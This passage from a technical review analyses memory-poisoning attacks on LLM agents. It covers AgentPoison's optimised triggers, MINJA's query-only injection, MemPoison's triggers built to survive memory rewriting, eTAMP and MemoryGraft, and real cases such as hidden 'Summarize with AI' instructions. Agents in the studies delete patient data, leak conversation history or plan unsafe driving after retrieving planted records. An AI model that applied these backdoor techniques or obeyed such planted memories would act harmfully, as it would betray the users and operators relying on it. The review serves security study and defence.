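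A reviewer who reads one such record will see a sensible decision and, at most, an odd phrase in the description. To detect the pattern, the reviewer would have to compare several of these records and notice that the phrase always appears with a decision to stop. The driving agent's memory contains only 20 of them among about 23,000 records.

This method needs genuine cases that end in the target action. Driving data contain plenty of stops, but a memory of successful look-ups in hospital tables is unlikely to contain many deletions. The model may also correctly attribute the stop in a genuine case to the bicycle, which explains it at least as well as the phrase does. An altered record leaves the phrase as the only visible reason for the action. Chen and colleagues used genuine actions for the driving agent and altered ones for their other two agents, so their results don't show which kind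 a model imitates more readily.

### The three agents and the measures of success

The driving agent, Agent-Driver, plans a car's path from a text description of the scene. The question-answering agent answers questions from the StrategyQA dataset using ReAct, a design in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching. The health-records agent is the modified EHRAgent.

| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
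|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | About 23,000 driving experiences | About 10,000 Wikipedia passages | About 700 solved cases |
| Planted records | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Trigger length | 6 tokens | 5 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Action in the planted records | Genuine | Altered | Altered |
| Target action | Plan a sudden stop | Note in its reasoning that the trigger is present | State in its reasoning that it will delete a patient's data |
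| Harmful outcome | A planned path too far from the correct one | A wrong or unhelpful answer | A delete command in the code |
| Test requests | 250 | 229 | 100 |

Chen and colleagues report three measures for each agent. Retrieval success again requires all $K$ fetched records to be poisoned. The target-action rate is the share of successful retrievals in which the agent outputs the target action. End-to-end success is the share of all triggered requests that end in the harmful outcome.

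The target action and the harmful outcome are separate events. A driving agent can plan a sudden stop in a scene where the car should be slowing down anyway. The researchers therefore compare the agent's planned path $\hat\zeta$ with the correct path $\zeta$ over the next three seconds and count an attack as successful if

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_t^{t+T}\lVert\hat\zeta(s)-\zeta(s)\rVert^2\,ds>\tau_s .$$

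The left side is the average squared distance between the two paths, and $\tau_s$ is the largest deviation that still counts as safe. A path that exceeds this limit counts as bad planning, but it may not lead to a collision.

Chen and colleagues ran each agent on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with two types of embedding model, one contrastive and one trained jointly with a language model. They trained both embedding models for the driving agent on its own data because its scene descriptions consist largely of numbers. The other two agents used published versions of DPR and REALM.

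They compared AgentPoison with four older ways of producing a trigger:

- GCG uses gradients to find a string that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Here, it optimised only for the target action and ignored retrieval.
- AutoDAN evolves readable prompts that get past a model's safety training. The researchers added retrieval to its objective because it did badly without it.
- CPA is the corpus poisoning method of Zhong and colleagues.
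- BadChain plants examples with a faulty reasoning step in a prompt and makes no attempt to influence retrieval.

### The published results

AgentPoison averaged 81.2% retrieval success, a 59.4% target-action rate and 62.6% end-to-end success across all twelve combinations. CPA, the strongest of the older methods, averaged about 58% for retrieval and 49% end to end. Both language models are long out of date, so these figures show how the attack performed against the agents of 2024.

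| Agent | Language model | Embedding model | Retrieval success (%) | Target-action rate (%) | End-to-end success (%) | Accuracy without and with the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-3.5 | Contrastive | 80.0 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 91.6 / 91.1 |
| Driving | GPT-3.5 | Joint | 84.4 | 64.9 | 59.6 | 92.7 / 92.0 |
| Driving | Llama 3 | Contrastive | 78.0 | 94.7 | 54.7 | 83.6 / 84.0 |
| Driving | Llama 3 | Joint | 82.4 | 93.2 | 58.9 | 83.0 / 82.4 |
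| Questions | GPT-3.5 | Contrastive | 65.5 | 73.6 | 58.6 | 66.7 / 65.7 |
| Questions | GPT-3.5 | Joint | 64.7 | 54.7 | 70.7 | 59.6 / 57.6 |
| Questions | Llama 3 | Contrastive | 58.4 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 47.5 / 47.5 |
| Questions | Llama 3 | Joint | 66.7 | 21.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 / 47.0 |
| Records | GPT-3.5 | Contrastive | 98.9 | 97.9 | 58.3 | 73.0 / 72.9 |
| Records | GPT-3.5 | Joint | 97.9 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 71.6 / 74.8 |
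| Records | Llama 3 | Contrastive | 100.0 | 21.5 | 65.6 | 37.7 / 41.0 |
| Records | Llama 3 | Joint | 96.7 | 7.7 | 68.9 | 32.8 / 34.4 |

According to the abstract, the attack's average success rate is at least 80% on each agent. End-to-end success averages 57.5% for driving, 68.5% for question answering and 61.6% for health records, so the 80% figure can't refer to end-to-end harm. It fits retrieval success better, which averages 81.2% for driving and 98.4% for health records, but only 63.8% for question answering.

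Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points. You get this figure from their table only if you treat settings where accuracy rose as having no change. Counting the gains, the average change is close to zero. The largest single loss is 4.0 points, for question answering with Llama 3 and the jointly trained embedding model.

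The target-action rate depends heavily on the language model. GPT-3.5 produced the target action in 55% to 98% of successful retrievals. The driving agent's version of Llama 3, a small model fine-tuned for the task, did so in more than 93%. The much larger general-purpose Llama 3 that ran the other two agents did so in only 8% to 23%, even though retrieval was about as successful as with GPT-3.5.

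The choice of trigger seems to matter much less once the agent has fetched the records. With the fine-tuned Llama 3 and the contrastive embedding model, the target-action rate was between 90% and 95% for AgentPoison and all four older methods, although their retrieval success ranged from 12.5% to 78.0%. In that setting, AgentPoison's advantage came almost entirely from retrieval.

### How much of the harm comes from the attack

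For question answering with Llama 3 and the contrastive embedding model, the reported end-to-end success rate is 72.3%. If every harmful outcome required retrieving a full set of poisoned records and then taking the target action, this rate could not exceed the product of the rates for those two steps, which is 0.584 × 0.225, or about 13%. Most of the harmful outcomes must therefore have come about in some other way.

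One explanation is that the agent was often wrong even without an attack. In question answering, the harmful outcome is a wrong or unhelpful answer. With GPT-3.5 and the jointly trained embedding model, the agent answered 40.4% of questions incorrectly when it was not attacked. In the other three settings, it was wrong on 33.3% to 52.5% of questions. These errors count towards the attack's end-to-end success if they recur when the trigger is present.

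BadChain's results show how large this base rate can be. With Llama 3 and the jointly trained embedding model, BadChain filled all $K$ places for only 1.2% of questions and never produced the target action after a successful retrieval. Its end-to-end success rate was still 45.1%, slightly below the unattacked agent's error rate of 49.0%.

A fairer estimate subtracts the base rate. If the agent gets a share $b$ of questions wrong without the attack and a share $h$ wrong with it, the attack raises the error rate by $h-b$, which is between 20 and 30 percentage points for AgentPoison. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, it spoils a share $(h-b)/(1-b)$ of the answers that would have been right. That share is between 38% and 51% in the four settings, which is still serious but well below 59% to 73%.

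Even this estimate may overstate the effect of the poisoned records. The trigger is a strange phrase in the middle of a question, and it could confuse the model or cause the agent to retrieve irrelevant passages even if no records were planted. Chen and colleagues could have separated the trigger's effect from that of the records by adding the trigger to requests while the memory was clean, but their main comparison gives only the unattacked agent's accuracy on ordinary requests.

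Base errors explain much less of the attack's success in the health-records results, because misreading a question about aspirin would not normally lead an agent to delete anything. With Llama 3 and the contrastive embedding model, BadChain's trigger filled all $K$ places with poisoned records for only 31.1% of requests but led to a delete command for 65.6%. AgentPoison had the same end-to-end success rate, but its retrieval success rate was 100%. Some deletions probably resulted from a mixture of poisoned and legitimate records, which the strict retrieval measure counts as a failure. If so, that measure underestimates how often retrieval is good enough for the attacker.

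With GPT-3.5 and the contrastive embedding model, the agent fetched only poisoned records for 98.9% of health-records requests. It said it would make the deletion in 97.9% of those cases, but only 58.3% of requests ended with a delete command in the code. So the agent wrote no delete command for about four in ten of the deletions it announced. Chen and colleagues mention that these agents have built-in safety filters but don't show that the filters stopped these deletions. The agent might also simply have failed to write the command.

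Later studies of related attacks have controlled for the base rate. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) ran each task twice with the same random seed, once with an empty memory and once after the attack. It counted a success only if the first run was safe and the second produced the attacker's action. It also declined to compare its success rates with AgentPoison's, on the grounds that the attacks and measures differ too much.

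### Re-tests on other datasets and agents

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) re-tests AgentPoison as one of 13 attacks in its RAG Security Bench. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model fetched documents to answer from. Most of the paper's tests use plain question-answering systems of this kind, with Contriever as the embedding model, GPT-4o-mini as the language model and five fetched texts per question.

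The original attack plants worked examples for the model to imitate, whereas each text planted in the benchmark consists of the trigger and an instruction to refuse to answer. The attack succeeds if the system replies "I don't know". The benchmark results therefore show whether a model obeys a command in a fetched text, but provide little evidence about whether it imitates a bad example.

On four standard datasets, this version of AgentPoison succeeded on 99% to 100% of questions. For a fifth dataset, BoolQ, the main table lists a success rate of 0% and an accuracy of 100%, while a later table lists the reverse for the same test. The main table probably has the two figures swapped, since all the fetched texts were poisoned in the main test.

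Zhang and colleagues then added legitimate texts to each dataset. For every test question, they generated 5 or 30 texts that supported the correct answer and put the question at the start of each text. AgentPoison's success rate fell to between 0% and 5%. The attack failed because the system hardly ever retrieved a poisoned text.

Part of this fall may come from how the benchmark builds its planted texts. An original planted key is an ordinary request plus the trigger, so it resembles a triggered request in both its ordinary wording and its trigger. The benchmark's planted text contains no ordinary question, and its instruction also affects its vector. It also competes with texts that repeat the test question word for word. An agent's memory can contain near-copies of a routine request, but the benchmark adds them for every question, which makes the attack unusually hard.

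Tests of another attack, MINJA, suggest that relevant genuine records can protect a real agent too. MINJA uses only ordinary queries to make a health-records agent look up the wrong patient. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found that it succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini when the memory started empty. After they added six genuine records, two of them about the same patient, the success rate fell to about 7%. The test used a single question about one patient and an agent that ranks records by edit distance.

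The original MINJA study, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), found more mixed results. As the number of genuine records rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one health-records dataset, but stayed above 80% on another dataset and on a second agent. MINJA has no trigger to move requests away from genuine records, so its injected records compete directly with the genuine ones for retrieval. AgentPoison is designed to avoid that competition, and its near-total retrieval success among 700 genuine health records suggests that it can.

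Zhang and colleagues also ran AgentPoison on a ReAct agent with 10,000 memory entries, again using an instruction to refuse instead of a worked example. The attack's success rate ranged from 4% to 83%, depending on the language model.

| Language model | AgentPoison (%) | Refusal instruction stored under the question's own vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59 | 79 |
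| GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 77 |
| Hunyuan-Lite | 26 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 43 |

The right-hand column comes from an attack in which the attacker knows the question in advance and uses its vector as the key, so the agent should nearly always fetch the planted entry. DeepSeek-V3 refused to answer in 82% of those cases but in only 16% of AgentPoison's. Since both attacks use an instruction to refuse, many of AgentPoison's failures on this agent probably happened before the instruction reached the model. A ReAct agent usually writes its own search queries, and some models may leave out a trigger phrase that seems unrelated to the question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are highly vulnerable, which fits the right-hand column better than the AgentPoison results.

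The base-rate problem also affects Zhang and colleagues' tests of multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites the user's last question before searching. AgentPoison's reported success was between 29% and 72% across seven language models, although the system fetched no poisoned texts. The models evidently replied "I don't know", which counted as success, for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that triggers often produced this reply in an unpoisoned system. For their main tests, they removed questions that drew it without an attack, but the problem remained in the multi-turn tests.

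### Newer language models

The newest models in the benchmark, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025. No known study has re-tested AgentPoison on the frontier models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from other memory attacks, which mostly plant false facts, preferences or instructions and don't use an optimised trigger.

*MemForm* (2026) covers attacks on the step in which an agent turns its experience into memories. On multiple-choice questions, these attacks succeeded on average in 80.9% of eligible cases with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 65.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 36.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Without an attack, the three models answered only 0.1% to 1.2% of questions wrong, so ordinary errors can explain very little of the attacks' success.

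Two other studies measure how often poisoned memories affect an agent's behaviour once the agent has fetched them. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports an average of 60%. Newer models still often act on such memories. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the rate for tasks related to the attacker's goal ranged from 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89% with Gemini 3.1, and GPT-5.5 was among four models at 79% to 83%.

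End-to-end success in *Hidden in Memory* was lower and varied much more, because the attack also has to get the false memory stored and retrieved. Success ranged from 3% to 66% on tasks related to the attacker's goal, but was at most 5% on unrelated tasks, where the agent has little reason to fetch the false memory. An optimised trigger is meant to get the memory retrieved even then.

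## How poisoned records get into the memory

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison by placing the poisoned records in the memory themselves, and they assume that an attacker could do the same. How realistic the attack is depends heavily on that assumption. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) sorts memory attacks partly by who writes the harmful record. An attacker with direct access writes it, while others work through queries and files, content that the agent reads, or other agents that pass an idea on. In these indirect cases, the agent usually writes the record itself and may not keep the attacker's wording, which is a serious problem for an attack that depends on an exact phrase.

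### Direct access to the store

Direct access is most plausible when the agent searches a collection that outsiders can edit. The question-answering agent in the AgentPoison tests searches Wikipedia passages, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. An attacker could also add text to a public forum, a company-wide document folder, or a set of solved cases that the agent's developers download from someone else. But an editor may delete a passage containing an odd phrase before the agent's operator copies the page.

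The driving and health-records agents in those tests have private memories. An outsider would need a stolen password, a badly configured database or an accomplice to change either one. Someone with that much access to a hospital's systems might be able to delete a patient's data without involving the agent. Poisoning the memory would still appeal to them because the agent would delete the data later, under its own permissions.

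*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) uses the term "direct memory injection" for editing stored conversation logs or state files. In indirect injection, the attacker manipulates the agent into contaminating its own memory. Much of the research since AgentPoison is about indirect injection, because the attacker needs no special access.

### Writing to memory through conversation

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues introduce MINJA, an attack that requires only an ordinary user's account. It works on agents that keep one memory for all users and save each request together with the reasoning that answered it. The attacker chooses a victim term, such as one patient's ID, and wants the agent to look up a different patient when another user later asks about that one.

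The attacker can't write this false reasoning into the memory directly, so they have to get the agent to produce it. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a note claiming that the data is now filed under the second patient. The agent relies on the note in its reasoning and stores the whole exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with a shorter note. The agent retrieves its earlier answer as an example, so it repeats the false reasoning even though the note is shorter. After four or five rounds of shortening, the note is gone and the agent stores a plain question followed by the false reasoning. The shorter text is also easier to retrieve, because it resembles what another user would ask.

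Dong and colleagues tested a health-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agent stored the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions and repeated it for 76.8% of later questions containing the victim term. The repetition rate ranged from 57.0% for swapped patient IDs to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. Chance errors can explain little of this, since an agent would rarely invent such a specific false step. However, poisoned records made up a large share of the memory. A typical run mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones, a far higher proportion than in the AgentPoison tests.

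MINJA relies on the victim term instead of an optimised trigger. Users type this term anyway, so nobody has to add a strange phrase to their requests. But the attack affects only requests about one patient, drug or product, and each new term needs new records. The attacker optimises nothing against an embedding model, so the choice of model should matter little. Dong and colleagues found stable results on the health-records agent with six embedding models, including DPR, ANCE, REALM and BGE.

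Researchers disagree mainly about whether a memory shared between users is realistic. Dong and colleagues consider it common, because an agent needs many past cases to learn from. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, call it unrealistic, because users typically have their own memories. Each description fits some products. Developers of a personal assistant have good reason to keep users' memories separate, but Wang and colleagues point to workplace assistants that keep one memory for a whole chat channel. There, any member can influence what the agent later tells the others. If every user has a separate memory, a MINJA attacker can poison only their own, unless they take over someone else's account.

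*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the conversation to a single message. The first part of the message is an anchor, a passage full of words people use when asking about a topic such as health. It should make the memory system return the message for later questions on that topic. The second part is a short string that makes the language model give a fixed answer. The attacker needs the weights of the agent's language model to find this string by gradient search, but needs no knowledge of the embedding model. AgentPoison's search instead takes its gradients from the embedding model.

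On MemoryOS, a memory system that combines embeddings with keywords, the agent retrieved the planted message for 46.5% of questions on the topic and gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases, so the attack succeeded end to end on 35.6% of questions. On MemGPT, another memory system, the end-to-end success rate was 18.1%. Retrieval was highest for the first question on the topic after the attack, at 61.4%, and averaged 35.4% over the first 50. The decline is inherent to the design, because the anchor puts the message among ordinary records on the same topic, and each new record competes with it for retrieval.

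The optimised string also transferred poorly between model sizes. A string built for a 7-billion-parameter language model never worked on the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions from the same family. Optimising the string on two sizes at once raised success after retrieval to 36.8% and 64.2% on those versions.

### Writing to memory through documents and web pages

An attacker who can't talk to the agent may still be able to publish something the agent reads. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes attacks in which a web page, document, email or tool output contains an instruction to remember something. The simplest version imitates a user's request to save a preference. In a subtler version, the instruction is to save the entry when the user next answers "yes", so that an unrelated reply looks like consent.

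In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hide poisoned experiences in a README file, the introductory document that comes with a software project. They attack a data-analysis agent that runs code it finds in such documents. The code builds a memory store with 100 normal solved cases and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on the data. The attack uses no trigger. The unsafe cases carry labels like "validated" and answer common questions, so the agent should retrieve them during ordinary work.

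Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 handwritten requests. The unsafe cases made up 9% of the memory but 47.9% of the records retrieved (23 of 48). This is partly because the agent combines the results of a keyword search and an embedding search, so a record needs to rank highly in only one of them. Srivastava and He also conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. The attack also requires more access than it seems to, because if an agent runs any code it finds in a README file, the attacker can already do a great deal of damage without altering its memory.

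In eTAMP, an attack by Zou and colleagues, the attacker can only add user-generated content to a website, for example on a product page. A web agent visits the page while working for its user and saves a full record of the task, including the text it saw. During a later task, that record returns to the agent's prompt as past experience, and the agent may follow an instruction hidden in it. The attack doesn't need the agent to run code, and the attacker doesn't need to share the memory, which belongs to one user.

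In eTAMP, the planted instruction specifies the site or situation in which the agent should act, and the user's request contains no trigger phrase. The harmful action can take place on a different website from the one with the planted text. A rule restricting the agent to its current site would not stop this, because by then the agent has permission to use the second site.

The highest success rates were 32.5% with GPT-5-mini, 23.4% with GPT-5.2 and 19.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. Success rose by up to eight times when the researchers made the websites frustrating to use, with garbled text or clicks that had no effect. Zou and colleagues inserted the poisoned record directly into the agent's prompt, so these figures only describe what an agent does once the record is there. An agent that had to find the record among thousands of others would probably follow it less often. The researchers also tested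 only memories that keep the original text, leaving open whether summarising would weaken the attack.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) assumes an even weaker attacker, who can publish text but can't send the agent a query, see its output or learn its settings. The attacker tries to make a personal or coding agent save an instruction that later makes it disclose private information. Unlike a MINJA attacker, this attacker can't adjust the text after a failed attempt.

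### What memory systems do before they store

AgentPoison relies on the memory keeping the planted text exactly as the attacker wrote it. In many newer memory systems, a language model instead selects what seems worth keeping from each conversation, breaks it into separate facts, and rewrites them or merges them with older entries. Wang and colleagues tested three such systems. A-Mem writes summaries and tags, LangMem turns conversations into structured entries, and Mem0 extracts important facts and updates the existing ones.

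This processing can disable a trigger in several ways. Suppose an attacker's message contains a meaningless phrase and a recommendation for a hotel. The memory system may save only the recommendation and discard the phrase as noise. It may save the two as separate facts, in which case a triggered request fetches the phrase without the recommendation. Or it may keep them together but rewrite the phrase in normal English, so that it no longer matches the phrase in later requests.

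In the two-number example of a trigger search, the planted key was at (0, 1), and a second request with the trigger had a similarity of 0.96 to it. If the memory system removes the trigger before storing the text, the key goes back to (1, 0) and the similarity drops to 0.28, the same as for a legitimate record at that point. The trigger still moves the request into an empty region, but the planted record is no longer there.

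Wang and colleagues developed MemPoison to get around this processing. (Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a separate benchmark.) Their attack changes both the message and the trigger. A language model first writes a sentence in which neither the trigger nor the harmful content makes sense without the other, so the memory system is more likely to keep them as one fact. The search for a trigger also favours text that looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite a text.

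To find such a trigger, the attacker uses a model trained to recognise names. The attacker uses this model's gradients to shortlist tokens that would make the trigger look more like a name, then picks the one that best improves the trigger's position in the embedding space. Unlike AgentPoison's search, this one needs only output vectors from the embedding model, although Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has the weights of a surrogate model.

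The comparison covered attacks on a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 legitimate memory entries. In the table, "stored" means both the trigger and the harmful content reached the memory in some form. "Success" means the agent's answer to a triggered request followed the harmful content. The ranges span the results for the three agents.

| Memory system | AgentPoison: stored (%) | AgentPoison: success (%) | MINJA: success (%) | MemPoison: stored (%) | MemPoison: success (%) |
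|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept unchanged | 100 | 43–72 | 6–45 | 100 | 92–99 |
| A-Mem | 12–87 | 6–31 | 11–26 | 98–100 | 89–90 |
| LangMem | 46–79 | 0–2 | 1–3 | 91–100 | 77–83 |
| Mem0 | 1–57 | 0–2 | 3–14 | 94–98 | 91–95 |

AgentPoison works reasonably well when the memory keeps the text unchanged, even though the attacker enters it through conversation. It almost never succeeds on LangMem and Mem0. With LangMem, the trigger and harmful content both reached the memory in about half to three quarters of attempts, but the poisoned entry was the top result for at most 2% of triggered requests. Splitting and rewriting the text evidently hindered the attack there more than deletion did.

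The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older attacks. By default, Wang and colleagues planted one record in a single turn of conversation, while Chen and colleagues planted more and had direct access. MINJA normally builds up its records over many questions. A fairer control is MemPoison's own trigger placed next to the harmful content without the connecting sentence. That version succeeded in 10% to 18% of cases on A-Mem and never on LangMem or Mem0. An optimised trigger therefore helps little on these systems unless the surrounding text connects it to the harmful content.

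The resemblance to a name matters too, though less. Without that part of the search, success on Mem0 fell from 91–95% to 36–68%. The best trigger length was three tokens. A single token was too weak to control retrieval, and the memory system more often shortened or paraphrased triggers of four or five tokens. Longer triggers generally did better in the AgentPoison tests, where the memory kept every token.

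The stored poisoned entry was still the top result for more than 95% of triggered requests when the memory held 7,000 legitimate entries. The attack also succeeded at least 90% of the time after 40 more rounds of ordinary conversation.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source agent, through its normal chat interface. They presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's personal preference, then started a new session and asked medical questions containing the trigger. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time with four of the seven language models they tried, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6.

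In an earlier test, where a separate memory system decided what to store and Claude only answered questions, Claude followed the poisoned memory 88% of the time. In Hermes Agent, the same model also decided what to remember, and it stored the poison in only 20% of attempts. This suggests that a model may be more careful about what it writes to memory than about what it reads from it, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

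### How far memory systems differ

MemoryDojo, a November 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows a planted instruction through a long series of tasks. It has 155 series of 3 to 60 sessions, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Ninety-three series stay within one kind of work, and 31 mix all four. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed series after loading about 50 earlier conversations into the memory.

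The researchers add the instruction once to a tool's output, usually in the first session, and the attacker does nothing more. After each session, the memory system processes and stores what happened using its own method. Before the next session, it retrieves the content it selects as relevant. There is no trigger phrase, so for the attack to work, the instruction must be retrieved during ordinary tasks.

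Insertion is the share of runs in which the memory contains at least a recognisable fragment of the instruction after the first exposure. Retrieval is the share of later tasks for which the memory returns such content. For later behaviour, Yang and colleagues measure the share of later tasks on which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the share of runs in which it does so at least once. They exclude the agent's immediate reaction in the first session.

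They tested a plain instruction and an optimised one, which a language model had repeatedly rewritten using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs. The table gives results for series within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's language model. The figure before each arrow is for the plain instruction, and the figure after it is for the optimised one.

| Memory system | Insertion (%) | Retrieval (%) | Later tasks affected (%) | Runs affected (%) |
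|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100.0 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

The systems differ much more in retrieval than in insertion. Graphiti stores the instruction almost every time but returns it for only about a third of later tasks. It keeps a full copy of each session, but its searches return only short facts extracted from that copy. Those facts often omit the instruction. A-Mem searches notes that retain much of the session's text. Memora also extracts facts, but it can follow a link from a harmless fact back to the original session and so bring the instruction into the prompt.

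Mem0 almost completely defeated AgentPoison's trigger, but in the MemoryDojo tests it returned the plain instruction for more than half of later tasks. This is probably because Mem0's rewriting preserves meaning better than wording. An instruction can survive a paraphrase, and MemoryDojo counts a paraphrased instruction as stored, but a trigger survives only if it looks like something the rewriter will copy.

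A poisoned record can also lead to more poisoned records, because when an agent follows a retrieved instruction, the memory system stores that session, including the harmful action. With the optimised instruction on A-Mem, about 63% of the tasks that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one of these later records. Deleting the original record would not be enough in those cases. This weakens one advantage defenders have against memory attacks compared with backdoors in a model's weights, which is that they can delete the poisoned records.

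Loading earlier conversations into the memory made all five systems more resistant, reducing the share of later tasks affected to between 0% and 5.3%. On Letta, retrieval dropped from 55.7% to 7.9% and the agent never followed the instruction. On Memora, the agent still followed it at least once in 45.2% of runs. Most of the tests used an empty memory, so they probably overstate how often an untriggered instruction would affect an agent that has been in use for months.

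All these tests used the same embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The differences between systems therefore come from how they store and search their records, and the benchmark provides no evidence about how the embedding model affects the attack.

### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

Security researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on working products. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* describes how Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a compromised web page to plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory. The instruction survived a restart, and in later conversations the agent secretly sent out the conversation history. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) mentions a similar demonstration on Google's Gemini, in which malicious instructions persisted across sessions. Researchers also poisoned the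 shared conversation history of ElizaOS, an agent for cryptocurrency transactions, and affected its later interactions with other users. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone is using them against real victims.

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning in practice comes from marketing. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the link passes the hidden instructions to the user's AI assistant as part of the prompt. The instructions are to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

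These companies wrote plain instructions and relied on users to click, so they didn't need access to a memory store or knowledge of an embedding model. But Microsoft counted attempts, and a prompt on a website doesn't prove that any assistant saved the instruction or changed its recommendations because of it.

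## What the attacker must know about the embedding model

An AgentPoison trigger is built for one particular embedding model, unlike the plain instructions behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons. To find such a trigger, the attacker must be able to compute a request's position in the embedding space, using the agent's own embedding model or a similar one.

Access to the embedding model is separate from access to the memory, and an attacker may have one without the other. A hospital employee might be able to edit an agent's records without knowing which embedding model it uses. A stranger might have a copy of the model but no way to write to the memory. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, ranks AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM by what the attacker can write to the memory, from any record down to a single entry.

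### Levels of access

An attacker can do the most when they have the embedding model's weights. They can privately compute the vector of any text as often as they like, and they can compute gradients. AgentPoison, Phantom and the corpus poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues all rely on this access.

Many companies sell access to an embedding model through an API, an interface that takes a text from a customer's program and returns a vector. An attacker with only this access can't compute gradients, but can compute the exact similarity of any two texts. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) and *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) describe attacks that need only these vectors.

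Other systems show only a ranked list of results or the agent's answer. The attacker can then plant a record, send a request and see whether the record had any effect. This is much less informative than a similarity score. If a record is far from the top results, a slightly better version will produce the same answer, so the attacker can't tell that it is better. Each attempt also leaves another suspicious record in the memory. MemoryDojo comes closest to this trial-and-error approach with its optimised instructions, which Yang and colleagues refined using feedback from practice runs.

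An attacker may also have access only to a surrogate embedding model. They must then compute the whole attack on the surrogate, and it works only if it transfers to the agent's own model. Wang and colleagues assume this for MemPoison. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) likewise optimises texts on a known model and then tests them on others treated as unknown. PipePoison, the attack in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), also uses a language model to write substitutes for the victim's requests and memory records.

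Finally, the attacker may know nothing about the embedding model. They can still write about a subject that users ask about and expect any reasonable model to embed the text close to those requests. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) calls this semantic camouflage and contrasts it with optimised triggers. This approach works mainly for requests on that subject. In one set of tests in *Hidden in Memory*, a language model chose which memories to use, and it picked the poisoned one 90% to 95% of the time when the request was close to the attacker's goal, but only 3% to 8% when the request was about something else.

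| What the attacker has | What they can compute | Main attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Vectors and gradients for any text | AgentPoison, Phantom, corpus poisoning |
| Vectors from an API | The similarity of any two texts, but no gradients | Chang and colleagues, *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* |
| A ranking or the agent's answers | Whether a planted text had an effect | The optimised instructions in MemoryDojo |
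| A surrogate model | Vectors and gradients on the surrogate only | MemPoison, PipePoison |
| Nothing | Nothing | MINJA, InjecMEM, MemoryGraft |

In some memory systems, a planted record can reach the prompt without resembling the request. Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the prompt, without using the embedding model to retrieve it. In one run that Yang and colleagues traced, the planted instruction entered this part of memory in the first session and was still first in the agent's list of memories before the twentieth session. When Memora follows a link from a harmless fact to a poisoned session, the embedding model only has to retrieve the fact.

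### What gradients add

With gradients, the attacker does not have to test every possible token. Chen and colleagues list a batch size of 64 requests, so trying all of about 30,000 replacements for one token of the trigger would require computing about 1.9 million vectors. With the gradient, each step requires only about 6,500, of which 64 are for computing the gradient and 6,400 are for testing 100 candidates.

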